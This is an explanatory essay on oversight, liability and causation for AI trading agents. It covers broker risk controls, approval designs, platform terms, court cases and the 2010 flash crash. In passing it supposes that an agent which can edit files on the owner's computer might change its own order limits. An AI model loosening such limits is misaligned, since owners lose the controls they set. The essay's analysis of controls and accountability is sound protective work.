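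| Before an order | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital thresholds, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates | Limit prices, order values, order volumes and the number of messages; disable a strategy after a set number of repeats |
| During trading | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Stopping | No separate kill function | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once |

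Both require the firm to block some orders without waiting for a person. Under the SEC rule, the broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so a customer's agent cannot loosen them. But those limits exist to contain the broker's exposure, so an agent could lose all the cash in a customer's account without exceeding any of them.

RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more specific about emergencies. It requires firms to have a kill function, which cancels only orders that have not yet traded. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, calls an effective kill function essential, particularly when an algorithm is not behaving as expected. UK law contains the same requirement in its version of the regulation. RTS 6 also requires firms to plan how they will manage the positions they still hold, and to be able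 to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

It also makes blocks harder to override. A firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for that particular trade, and only after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. This leaves room for human judgement in the few cases where a person has time to use it. The trader at Citigroup, by contrast, acting alone, dismissed 646 soft warnings with one click.

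Rules do not guarantee working controls. Knight had been subject to Rule 15c3-5 for a year when its router failed, and its compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the requirements. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls before the 2022 error.

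Rule 15c3-5 imposes no duties on an owner who connects an LLM agent to a retail account, or on the company that supplies the model, unless either is a broker or dealer with market access. The broker's duties still apply to the agent's orders. The position in the EU is less clear. In *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026), Christiana Aristidou, who runs a technology law firm, says existing rules on algorithmic trading could cover some agents, such as those that determine an order's price, quantity or timing. She expects brokers and platforms to do most of the work of controlling agents for now.

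Owners can still set their own limits, and the two failures suggest how. With a cap of $500 per order, an agent that places 60 orders an hour could still trade $30,000 an hour, so the owner also needs a cap on the total, like the basket limit that the London desk lacked. Each limit needs a review date, especially if the owner loosened it during a turbulent period.

### Is approval worth keeping?

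In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that relying on a person to be involved in every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", and that regulators had not designed their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind. She said more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw this as a possible change of direction for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. According to Adoni, Breeden also said in the discussion after the speech that human review was unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading.

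Her remark in the speech concerned all of an agent's actions, in payments as well as trading, and is compatible with asking a person to approve some of them. Whether there is time to ask also depends on the agent's speed. A person can't approve each trade by a program that makes thousands a second, but an agent that rebalances a pension once a month can easily wait a day for an answer.

Another objection to requiring the owner's approval is that it defeats the purpose of delegation. The owner has to be available, and a frightened owner can refuse a trade they planned while calm.

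The objection holds for agents that trade often, but not as a general rule. Clients in the Indian robo-advice study had to authorise every trade and still benefited from the tool, though they were not answering a stream of requests during a crash.

A sensible compromise is to require approval only for unusual orders. Suppose the agent can trade freely unless an order is worth more than a tenth of the account or uses borrowed money. If three of the 60 hourly requests meet those conditions, the owner spends four and a half minutes on review instead of 90, and has time to read each request properly. The conditions have to be in code outside the model, because an agent that decides which of its own orders need review may not recognise its worst mistake as unusual. The code also has to add up related orders, since an agent could split one large order into many small ones.

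The owner also has to decide what happens if they don't answer. Cancelling the request is usually the safe choice for a purchase. But if the agent needs approval to sell shares bought with borrowed money, cancelling may lead to a forced liquidation at a worse price. For that case, the owner could authorise a small sale in advance, with a minimum price, and require an answer for anything larger.

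## Who answers for the loss?

When an agent makes a bad trade, its owner loses money at once. The trade is normally binding whether a person or a program chose it, and the trader on the other side keeps the gain. It may take years to settle whether someone else should repay the owner or explain what happened.

People often confuse bearing a loss, being legally liable for it and being accountable for it. Someone bears a loss if it leaves them poorer. Someone is legally liable if a court, an arbitrator or a regulator can make them pay. Someone is accountable if they have to answer for a decision and face consequences for it, even when no court would award damages.

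Bearing a loss, being liable for it and being responsible for it can fall on different people. Citigroup bore the $48 million trading loss of May 2022 and was liable for the fines that followed. But somebody at the firm was responsible for the London desk having no limit on the value of a whole basket, nine years after New York introduced one. Fining the firm takes money from its shareholders but does not by itself make that person explain anything.

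### A tip that emptied the account

On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, an AI trading bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X but instead sent everything it held. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to a Finder article carried by Boston 25 News.

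The bot reported a loss of about $250,000. No independent source appears to confirm that figure, and the bot's own estimate is unreliable because it had just got the size of the transfer wrong. If the holdings were thinly traded, the owner could not have sold them all at the quoted price. The cause is also uncertain. Finder presents the case as a misread instruction, but a mistake about units or the balance would have produced the same transfer.

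Responsibility is unusually simple here, because the same person built and launched the bot. That person could have capped the size of transfers in code, and an instruction to "make no mistakes" does not replace such a cap. The loss might still shift to the recipient, since many legal systems let people reclaim money they paid by mistake. But the sender has to find the recipient first, and no bank can reverse a blockchain payment.

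### What each party controlled

Most agents involve more people. Suppose an owner's agent holds 300 shares worth $100 each. It reads an unsourced report of an investigation, as in Wang and Saxena's experiment, and sells all the shares at an average of $94. The report is false, the price returns to $100, and the owner is $1,800 worse off.

| | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
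| Owner | The instructions, the choice of model, the money at stake, whether to approve orders | That agents can act on bad information, because the broker warned of it |
| Agent builder | The software around the model, including any rule that a report needs a second source | How the agent handles false reports, by testing it |
| Model provider | The model's training, and when to change or withdraw it | The model's general habits, though not this owner's plans |
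| Broker | Which tools the agent can use, order limits, the connection itself | That many accounts were selling the same share at the same moment |
| The broker's senior managers | The launch date, the default settings, the budget for controls | What tests, complaints and earlier incidents had shown |

The owner knew in general terms that the agent could go wrong, but probably not that this model sells nearly everything in response to this kind of report. The builder could have found that out in an afternoon. The broker is best placed to see a wave of similar sales across its customers as it happens. The model provider may process requests from many of the same owners, but privacy terms can limit how it uses them. Under Robinhood's terms for the employee test of its agent, for example, the provider could use the data only to provide the service.

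One company can also fill several of these roles. Robinhood is only the broker for outside agents, but it also builds its in-app agents. According to Adoni, the technology lawyer Aristidou expects responsibility to follow capability, control and the ability to prevent harm. On that view, a broker that builds an agent should answer for more than one that only receives an agent's orders.

### What the customer agrees to

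The brokers' contracts follow a simpler principle, that the customer bears the risk of an investment decision. Finder found this in the disclosures of all five platforms it compared. A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni that the customer alone is responsible for an agent's design and for whatever it does. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, gives the same interpretation of Robinhood's disclosures.

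The table adds details from the platforms' own documents, including Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*. The SoFi entries and the entries on Coinbase's and Webull's liability rely on Finder's reading.

| | What stands between the agent and a trade | Who takes the loss under the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate account; approvals on by default for in-app agents | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders |
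| Public | The customer confirms a set of recurring transactions once, with no alert before each one | The customer; Public also caps its own liability |
| SoFi's Composer | The customer sets the trading rules beforehand and can test them on past prices | The customer, who makes the ultimate decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | Permissions set by the customer, and a separate portfolio if the customer wants one | The customer takes full responsibility |
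| Webull | Confirmation of each order in the hosted version; size limits in the self-hosted one | The customer; Webull accepts no liability for AI-directed losses |

The customers' protection differs much more than their legal position. With Webull's hosted service, the agent can only prepare an order, which the customer must confirm in Webull's app or desktop program. Finder's comparison omits this confirmation step. A customer who runs Webull's software on their own computer instead gets default limits of $10,000 and 1,000 units per order, which the customer can change. An agent that can edit files on that computer might be able to change the limits too.

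Coinbase launched its service before customers could set a maximum trade size, a feature it promised "soon". Finder later listed such limits among the safeguards.

Public's contract shows how far a broker can limit what it owes. For claims the contract does not exclude altogether, Public will pay at most what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A customer who paid $10 a month could recover at most $120, and one who paid nothing could recover nothing. The customer also bears the risk that a faulty price feed triggers a sale, and agrees to cover Public's losses and legal costs from claims arising from the customer's use of the service.

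On the page that advertises its in-app agents, Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". That is a fair description of a program that a customer wrote at home, but it is less convincing for an agent that runs on Robinhood's tools and interface, even though another company supplies the model.

All these companies also insist that the agent's output is not advice, and US law gives them a reason to. Under an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. This duty does not arise if the customer made the decision alone, because the broker has recommended nothing. By contrast, Coinbase Advisor, a separate Coinbase product, is a registered investment adviser, so it owes clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must put their interests first. It also asks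 the customer to approve every action, and its terms still leave the customer responsible for the trading.

### What the terms cannot do

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term that waives a broker's duties under the Act or the SEC's rules. Under Public's contract, its limits on liability apply only as far as the law allows. If a broker's order checks fail in a way that breaks the market access rule, the SEC can act against the broker whatever the customer signed.

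However, the SEC can fine a broker without the customer receiving anything, and customers often cannot sue simply because a broker broke a rule. They may need to show that a breach of contract, negligence or deception caused their loss. Coinbase's US user agreement also requires binding arbitration for most disputes and rules out class actions, in which many customers sue together. A customer who lost $1,800 would have to bring the claim alone and could easily spend more on it than they recovered.

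The owner also can't expect to undo the trade. Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian regulatory reporting company, told Adoni it was very unlikely that an AI agent's trades would be invalid. The buyer of the 300 shares did nothing wrong and has no reason to give them back.

### Why investor insurance does not pay

In the US, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a non-profit funded by brokers, protects customers when a broker fails and their assets are missing. Each customer is covered for up to $500,000, of which at most $250,000 can be for cash. SIPC does not cover trading losses, though investors may assume that insurance covers what the contract does not.

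Suppose an agent buys 100 shares at $200 and the price falls to $120. The owner has lost $8,000, but all 100 shares are still in the account, so SIPC has nothing to replace. If the broker then collapsed and the shares were missing, SIPC would aim to restore the 100 shares or their current value of $12,000, not the $20,000 the agent paid.

Some brokers, such as Webull, buy extra insurance with much higher limits than SIPC's. Like SIPC, Webull's extra policies exclude falls in market value, and neither covers futures. SIPC does not protect cryptocurrency held through Robinhood. Excluding market losses is reasonable, since insurance against bad trades would encourage owners to let their agents gamble, but it means that an owner cannot rely on SIPC membership to cover losses from the agent's bad trades.

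### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

The leading judgment on a trade between programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a market maker whose program traded there without human involvement.

In April 2017, after an oversight by the exchange Quoine, its market-making program stopped posting new orders, leaving few orders to trade ether against bitcoin. Quoine's software then began forced liquidations, using market orders that bought ether at the best price available. That price was 10 bitcoin per ether, when the normal rate was about 0.04. It came from the program of B2C2, a trader on the exchange, which used it as a fallback when it had too little market data. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, 250 times the market value.

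Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. A contract can fail on that ground only if the seller knew of the mistake, but a program had made the sales for B2C2.

The majority asked what the person who wrote B2C2's program knew and intended from the time he wrote it until the trades. If he had expected the 10-bitcoin price to apply only when a buyer was mistaken, and had set it to profit from such mistakes, his knowledge could have counted against B2C2. The trial judge had found that he had no such purpose, and the majority agreed. They also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work rather than about the terms of the contracts. B2C2 therefore won on breach of contract, though not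 on its separate claim that Quoine held the coins on trust.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and a price 250 times the market rate would plainly have looked like a mistake. His test does not require guessing what a programmer had in mind months earlier, but it would make traders less certain that a completed trade is final, particularly after a crash, when many real prices look absurd.

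The court in *Quoine* did not decide what happens when a program can learn or choose its own prices. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same order), so the judges could trace the price to the person who typed it in. When an LLM agent chooses a price, its owner may have written only "sell when it looks expensive", and the model's developers know nothing about the trade. A court could look at the owner's knowledge, the builder's, or what a reasonable person would have noticed.

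### An AI-run fund that lost a fortune

*Tyndaris v MMWWVWM*, a dispute in the English High Court, concerned a customer's losses from automated trading. The Hong Kong investor Samathur Li had put money into an account run by the investment firm Tyndaris. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that a system called K1 predicted investors' mood from news and social media and then traded US share futures. The account lost more than $20 million in one day in February 2018. Tyndaris sued Li's company for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and the company counterclaimed for about $23 million.

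Li's side based its claim on what people at Tyndaris had said about K1, alleging that they had exaggerated what the system could do and how thoroughly they had tested it. Tyndaris denied this. A court can decide whether such statements were true without deciding the harder question of whether K1's trading was careless.

The case never produced a trial judgment on that claim, reportedly because the parties settled, so it does not establish whether an investment firm is liable for its AI's decisions. Writers on AI law still often discuss it as the first case of its kind. It suggests that a retail customer might base a claim on how a company advertised its agent, though companies also publish disclaimers. Robinhood advertises "Your team that never sleeps" on the same page where it warns that agents may be hard to monitor or stop. That warning would make it difficult for a customer to argue that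 the advertisement misled them.

Companies have had less success blaming the software itself. When Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay, according to the advocacy group Better Markets. The group also cites Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, who argues that an AI system lacks the capacity to be a legal agent, someone who acts for another person and owes them duties.

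Better Markets predicts that courts will probably hold companies to something close to strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm even if it was not careless. The Air Canada case does little to support this prediction for trading. The airline supplied the chatbot and a customer relied on its answers, whereas an owner who connects their own agent to a broker is in some ways closer to the airline's position than the customer's.

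### What officials have said

On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats put 13 questions about these problems to Paul Atkins, the chair of the SEC. They asked what liability developers of AI agents bear and when they must register as brokers or advisers. They also asked whether a broker's duties change if the customer uses someone else's agent. This question matters most for owners, who seem to bear much of the responsibility under the brokers' terms.

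The letter asked the SEC to reply by 31 July. When Finder published its comparison, it had found no report of a public reply, and the signatories, as members of the House minority, could not force the SEC to respond. According to Jarvis (2026), the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers in October not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" over AI, and said that guidance might be "too limited and too late". This advice was for investment advisers, so the questions about brokers and developers remain open.

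The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers day to day, expects firms to supervise the AI tools they use. Finder notes that FINRA's rules are the same for any technology. This avoids a loophole for AI, but it leaves unclear how closely a broker should supervise a customer's agent.

UK regulators took a firmer line in November, when four of them said that organisations which deploy AI agents remain responsible for their use and for complying with existing law (reported by Poultney, 2026). Under that position, an organisation that deploys an agent cannot blame the agent for a loss. It is less clear who has deployed the agent when a private customer runs an outside model through a broker's connection, and the broker and the customer could each say that the other deployed it.

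UK law can also hold senior managers personally accountable. Each senior manager of a bank or investment firm has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against the manager, but it must show that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. A manager would have a defence if they had approved a sound system of controls and an agent failed unexpectedly, but not if they had read repeated warnings and done nothing. The nearest US equivalent in trading, the SEC's market access rule, is narrower. It requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the broker's controls comply.

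India has gone furthest in tying retail algorithms to identifiable firms. A February 2025 circular from its securities regulator, SEBI, requires orders from an algorithm to carry an identifier supplied by the exchange. The broker is the principal and the algorithm's provider is its agent, so a customer with a complaint can go to the broker. If users cannot see an algorithm's logic, its provider must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again when its logic changes.

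These rules don't fit LLM agents well. An owner cannot see an LLM's logic, and a new version of the model might count as a change to that logic even if nobody has touched the agent's code. Investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only above a speed that the exchanges set at ten orders a second. An agent that sends 60 orders an hour is 600 times slower than that. An identifier shows which algorithm sent an order, but investigators would still need to find out who chose its instructions.

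### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than missing rules. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly blame someone for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. Makers and operators of ordinary machines usually can. When a machine learns from experience, its behaviour comes to depend on things that no programmer wrote and no operator chose. If nobody has enough control over what it does, nobody can fairly be blamed for it, which leaves a responsibility gap.

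An LLM agent seems to fit the description. No engineer decided that it should sell 300 shares because of an unsourced report, and its owner may not have imagined that it would.

The most persuasive reply is that people can be responsible for releasing something they know to be unpredictable. Someone who lets a dog off its lead near a busy road can be responsible for a crash without having predicted which car would swerve. An owner who turns approvals off has read that the agent may behave unexpectedly, and a company that sells agents to millions of people can be sure that some of them will do so. The blame then falls on the decision to run the agent without limits, rather than on the individual trade.

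The reply works less well when everyone has taken reasonable care. Suppose the builder tested the agent thoroughly, the broker set sensible limits, and the owner risked only a small sum, but the agent still lost it in a new way. Strict liability could decide who pays, as it does for some defective products. Better Markets also points to joint liability, which lets an injured person claim against any of several firms that contributed to the harm. Either rule could compensate the owner without showing that anyone deserves blame, and perhaps nobody does, as with many ordinary trading losses.

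The opposite danger is that people blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

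A retail owner chooses to use an agent and keeps any profit, whereas an operator such as a pilot does not choose the autopilot. It is therefore fair for the owner to bear ordinary trading losses.

But the term fits when a contract makes the owner responsible for something they could not control. Robinhood's terms for its employee test warned that the approval setting might be unavailable or might not work, yet testers remained responsible for every trade, including those placed while the setting was failing. They were volunteers trying an unfinished product, so the clause is less harsh than it would be for customers. The term also fits an owner whom a broker expects to check 60 requests an hour. If the owner approves a bad one after ten seconds, the record will show a human decision, and it will be easy to blame the owner even though the process gave them no real chance to decide well.

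### What real accountability needs

A person can meaningfully answer for an agent's decision if they knew about the risk or could reasonably have found out, had the authority and time to change what the agent did, and face a consequence for failing to use that authority.

In the example of the 300 shares, the owner was at work when the agent sold them. The owner faced the consequence and had the authority to stop the agent, but had no time to do so and did not know how the model tended to behave. Calling the owner accountable for that sale therefore means very little. The owner can fairly answer for the choices there was plenty of time to make the night before: how much money to put in the account, whether to borrow, and whether an order for the whole holding needed approval.

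The broker sees the orders and its code can block them in a fraction of a second, but its terms exempt it from most liability if it does nothing. Making it pay for every bad trade would go too far, because owners would then take larger risks at its expense. A narrower rule would hold the broker liable when a control it advertised fails, such as an approval setting that lets unapproved orders through. The builder could likewise be liable for tests it skipped, and the model provider for known faults it did not disclose.

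The first condition has to include what the person could reasonably have found out. Otherwise it could reward ignorance, since a manager who never reads the test results can truthfully say they did not know. Making the consequences too severe is also risky, because staff who expect to lose their jobs over any mistake may hide the small failures that would have warned the firm of a large one. A consequence can be milder than dismissal or a fine, such as having to explain the failure to the board and to the customers who lost money.

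Before launching an agent, a firm can check whether it meets the four conditions by writing down who can stop the agent, what information will reach that person, how quickly they have to act, and what happens if they do not. Knight Capital would have failed on the second of these, because nobody had the job of reading its 97 warning e-mails.

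## Why is the cause of a loss hard to establish?

A trading loss often has several causes, none of which would have done much harm alone. The owner's account statement shows the size of the loss. To work out how much any one cause contributed, an investigator also has to know what would have happened without it, and no record shows that directly.

### A loss with three causes

In an invented example, an agent holds 300 shares worth $100 each and follows a rule to sell everything on bad news. A false headline appears, the agent sells all 300 shares at an average of $92, and the price soon returns to $100. The owner has lost 300 × $8, or $2,400. Other agents selling the same share at the same time caused most of the fall in price.

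Suppose we could run the day again with some of these causes missing.

| What was present | Owner's loss |
|---|---|
| Headline, rule and other agents' sales | $2,400 |
| Headline and rule | $30 |
| Headline and other agents' sales | $0 |
| Rule and other agents' sales | $0 |
| Only one of the three, or none | $0 |

If no other agent sells, the owner's agent still sells in response to the headline, but at an average of $99.90. Without the rule, the agent keeps the shares and the price recovers. Without the headline, the agent has no bad news to act on, even if others are selling.

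Under the but-for test, something is a cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. Removing either the headline or the rule saves $2,400, and removing the other agents' sales saves $2,370. These savings add up to $7,170, almost three times what the owner lost, because they count the same dollars more than once. The owner and the person who invented the headline can each truthfully say that the whole loss would not have happened without what the other did.

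The but-for test can also miss a cause. Two accounts might have posted the same false headline, when either post alone would have set off the sales. Removing one post would not have prevented the loss, so under the test neither account caused it.

### Dividing the money

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint result so that the shares add up to the total. To apply it to a trading loss, we introduce the causes one at a time and record how much each adds to the loss. We repeat this for every possible order, and each cause's share is the average of the amounts it added.

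| Order of introduction | Headline adds | Rule adds | Other agents' sales add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline, rule, other sales | $0 | $30 | $2,370 |
| Headline, other sales, rule | $0 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Rule, headline, other sales | $30 | $0 | $2,370 |
| Rule, other sales, headline | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |
| Other sales, headline, rule | $0 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Other sales, rule, headline | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |
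| Average | $805 | $805 | $790 |

Three insurers could reasonably share a bill this way if each had covered one of the causes. The calculation does not divide blame, because it leaves out what anyone knew, intended or could have prevented. One person lied, the owner chose a careless rule, and the owners of the other agents may have done nothing unusual, yet the three shares differ by only $15.

The result is stranger with two false headlines. Each account's share is then $202.50, so the false news is assigned $405 of the loss instead of $805, and the share of the owner's rule rises to $1,007.50. The arithmetic is sound, because neither account was necessary once the other had also published false news, but that doesn't make either account's lie half as bad.

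Both methods also depend on losses that nobody observed, since the market runs only once, with every cause present. The but-for test needs one imagined loss for each cause, while the Shapley split needs the loss for every combination of causes, of which there are 8 for three causes and 1,024 for ten.

### The official account of the 2010 flash crash

Investigators faced this problem on a large scale after 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell almost 1,000 points below its opening level, mostly within minutes, and then quickly regained much of the loss. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent higher or lower than moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, according to a joint staff report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

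The staff spent almost five months on the report, and *The Flash Crash* quotes its account at length. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of US shares. The market was already volatile, and buyers were becoming scarce. The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Others later identified the company as Waddell & Reed.

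Fast traders and other dealers bought many of the first contracts, but they did not want to keep them. By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover.

The algorithm's target helps to explain how an ordinary-looking instruction could do so much damage. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, which sets the algorithm's sales target for the next minute at 1,800. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the target doubles to 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived. Something like this seems to have happened. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the staff's finding that the algorithm sold faster as volume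 rose, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. In 14 seconds just before the pause, fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

CME, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected within a day. It said that the fund company accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and that more than half of its order was executed while prices were recovering. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but its description of when the sales took place is consistent with the official account, in which the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the rest later.

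A trader's share of sales is not enough to establish whether its selling was a cause of the loss. Even a small share can use up the remaining bids when very few are left, and if a trader with a large share had not sold, somebody else might have.

Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* calls the order "large but basically unremarkable", because Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades. The official report calls it the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. Both descriptions can be true, and neither shows whether the order caused the crash. In the invented example, the headline causes no loss by itself, but removing it reduces the loss by $2,400. Similarly, an order that is harmless on most days could be a but-for cause of a crash when buyers are scarce.

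### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and his co-authors had all worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors. They used confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and how large a position it built up. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because these had traded very actively while keeping their holdings small on the three days before the crash.

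Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower dealers never held more than 1,500. Even if both groups had held their maximum at the same time, they could have absorbed only a small part of an order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further as they did so.

Kirilenko and colleagues also compared changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. For the high-frequency traders, the relationship during the crash was much the same as on the previous three days, while for the slower dealers it changed. This makes it less likely that the fast programs malfunctioned or switched strategy that afternoon, but trading behaviour that is harmless on other days can still deepen a crash. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim to separate cause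 from effect, because prices and holdings influence each other.

The study also gives the official report less independent support than it seems to, because the report's account of E-mini trading drew partly on an early version of the study.

### The trader in London

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would see more buyers or sellers than existed. They alleged that his program often offered 600 contracts at each of four prices a little above the market, and that on the day of the crash it replaced or changed its orders about 19,000 times before cancelling them. They also claimed that the spoofing had contributed to the crash, which made it another possible cause besides the fund company's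 order.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested this claim in *The Flash Crash*, a draft paper with the same main title as Kirilenko's. Their record of the E-mini order book was accurate to the millisecond and covered the ten best prices on each side. For 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they measured how the price moved in the five seconds after the balance between offers and bids changed.

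An extra 2,400 contracts on offer at Sarao's usual four price levels were associated with a price fall of only 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause, roughly 37,000 times as much. When the researchers left out the day of the crash, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also found that offers had heavily outnumbered bids on several other days in late April and early May without a crash following.

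Aldrich and colleagues concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao's trading, and that even if it wouldn't have, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen the result. Foreseeability matters because someone who sets off a disaster may not be to blame for its size if they couldn't have predicted it.

The tiny effect does not fully clear him of causing the crash, though, because it is an average over mostly ordinary days and a poor guide to a market with almost no buyers left. The researchers accept that some algorithms may have been monitoring for a build-up of offers away from the best price. If the build-up led other traders to leave the market, nobody can now rule out that the spoofing contributed to the crash.

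Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. Neither offence required proof that he had caused the crash, so his plea did not settle whether he had.

### A broken link between two markets

Menkveld and Yueshen proposed a different mechanism in another paper called *The Flash Crash*. Investors can trade the S&P 500 in Chicago through the E-mini, or on the stock exchanges through SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. If heavy selling makes the E-mini cheaper than SPY, traders called arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY at the same time. This keeps the two prices close and spreads the selling across buyers in both markets.

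Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link broke during the crash, leaving a large seller in Chicago to rely on Chicago's buyers alone, which can be extremely costly. In this account, the fund company looks more like one of the crash's victims than its sole culprit. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge summary by one of the two, recommends watching this kind of arbitrage more closely because a breakdown might give an early warning. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems fair.

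They date the breakdown to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. But Aldrich and colleagues found that SPY orders on Nasdaq kept responding to E-mini prices within about eight milliseconds until the pause, then stopped for nearly ten minutes. Both findings could be right, because arbitrageurs may have kept adjusting their orders after they had reached their risk limits and could no longer trade enough to close the gap between the prices. Still, the two methods date the breakdown differently, and its timing matters to any claim that it caused what followed.

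The cause of the recovery is also hard to establish. Public reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at almost the same time as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices began to recover. The recovery also came just after the five-second pause, which is the usual explanation for it. Stale prices may have frightened buyers away until the reports were labelled as late, or the delay may only have been a result of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues left the question open.

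### Why trading records did not end the dispute

Each group of researchers had detailed records, but with different gaps.

- Kirilenko and colleagues could see which accounts made each trade, but not the orders that never led to a trade. Any spoofing order that Sarao cancelled in time would be invisible in their data.
- Aldrich and colleagues could see those orders, but the exchange's public data do not identify the traders who placed them.
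- Menkveld and Yueshen had records from Waddell & Reed itself, but they used snapshots of the order book taken every 25 thousandths of a second, which can miss orders that come and go between them.

Researchers disagreed even about how the fund company's algorithm had traded. The data firm Nanex argued that the algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders. The difference matters because market sell orders use up the remaining bids. Posted offers don't, although they can still discourage others from paying more.

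Even complete records would not show what would have happened without the order. Other traders would have faced different prices, and their programs would have reacted to them. The records show what each program did at the actual prices, but an investigator would need its code to work out what it would have done at others. Nobody studying the crash had the code of every program in the market, and nobody could rerun the human traders' decisions.

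Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when E-mini prices followed a similar path in the same hour but without the sudden plunge and rebound. Message traffic was similarly heavy on both days, so it was probably not enough to cause a crash by itself. But the days differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause. They also built a simulated market in which a large sell order could produce a crash without any news. This shows that the official explanation is possible, but they accept that others are too.

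The best-supported explanation is still that a large order, executed without regard to price, met a market with few buyers. Aldrich and colleagues found this explanation consistent with their own data, which were quite different from Kirilenko's. It is less clear how much the fast traders and the broken link contributed, and whether the crash would have happened without the order.

### AXA Rosenberg's hidden error

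Investigators of the flash crash were looking for a cause that nobody knew, whereas some people at the investment firm AXA Rosenberg knew an important cause of clients' losses and hid it. The firm managed money for institutions, using a computer model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. According to the SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), an error in the model's code cost clients about $217 million. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

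One part of the model rated how attractive each company's shares were. Another estimated their risks, including the risk that all the shares in one industry or country would fall together. A program called the optimizer then balanced attractiveness against risk and recommended a portfolio.

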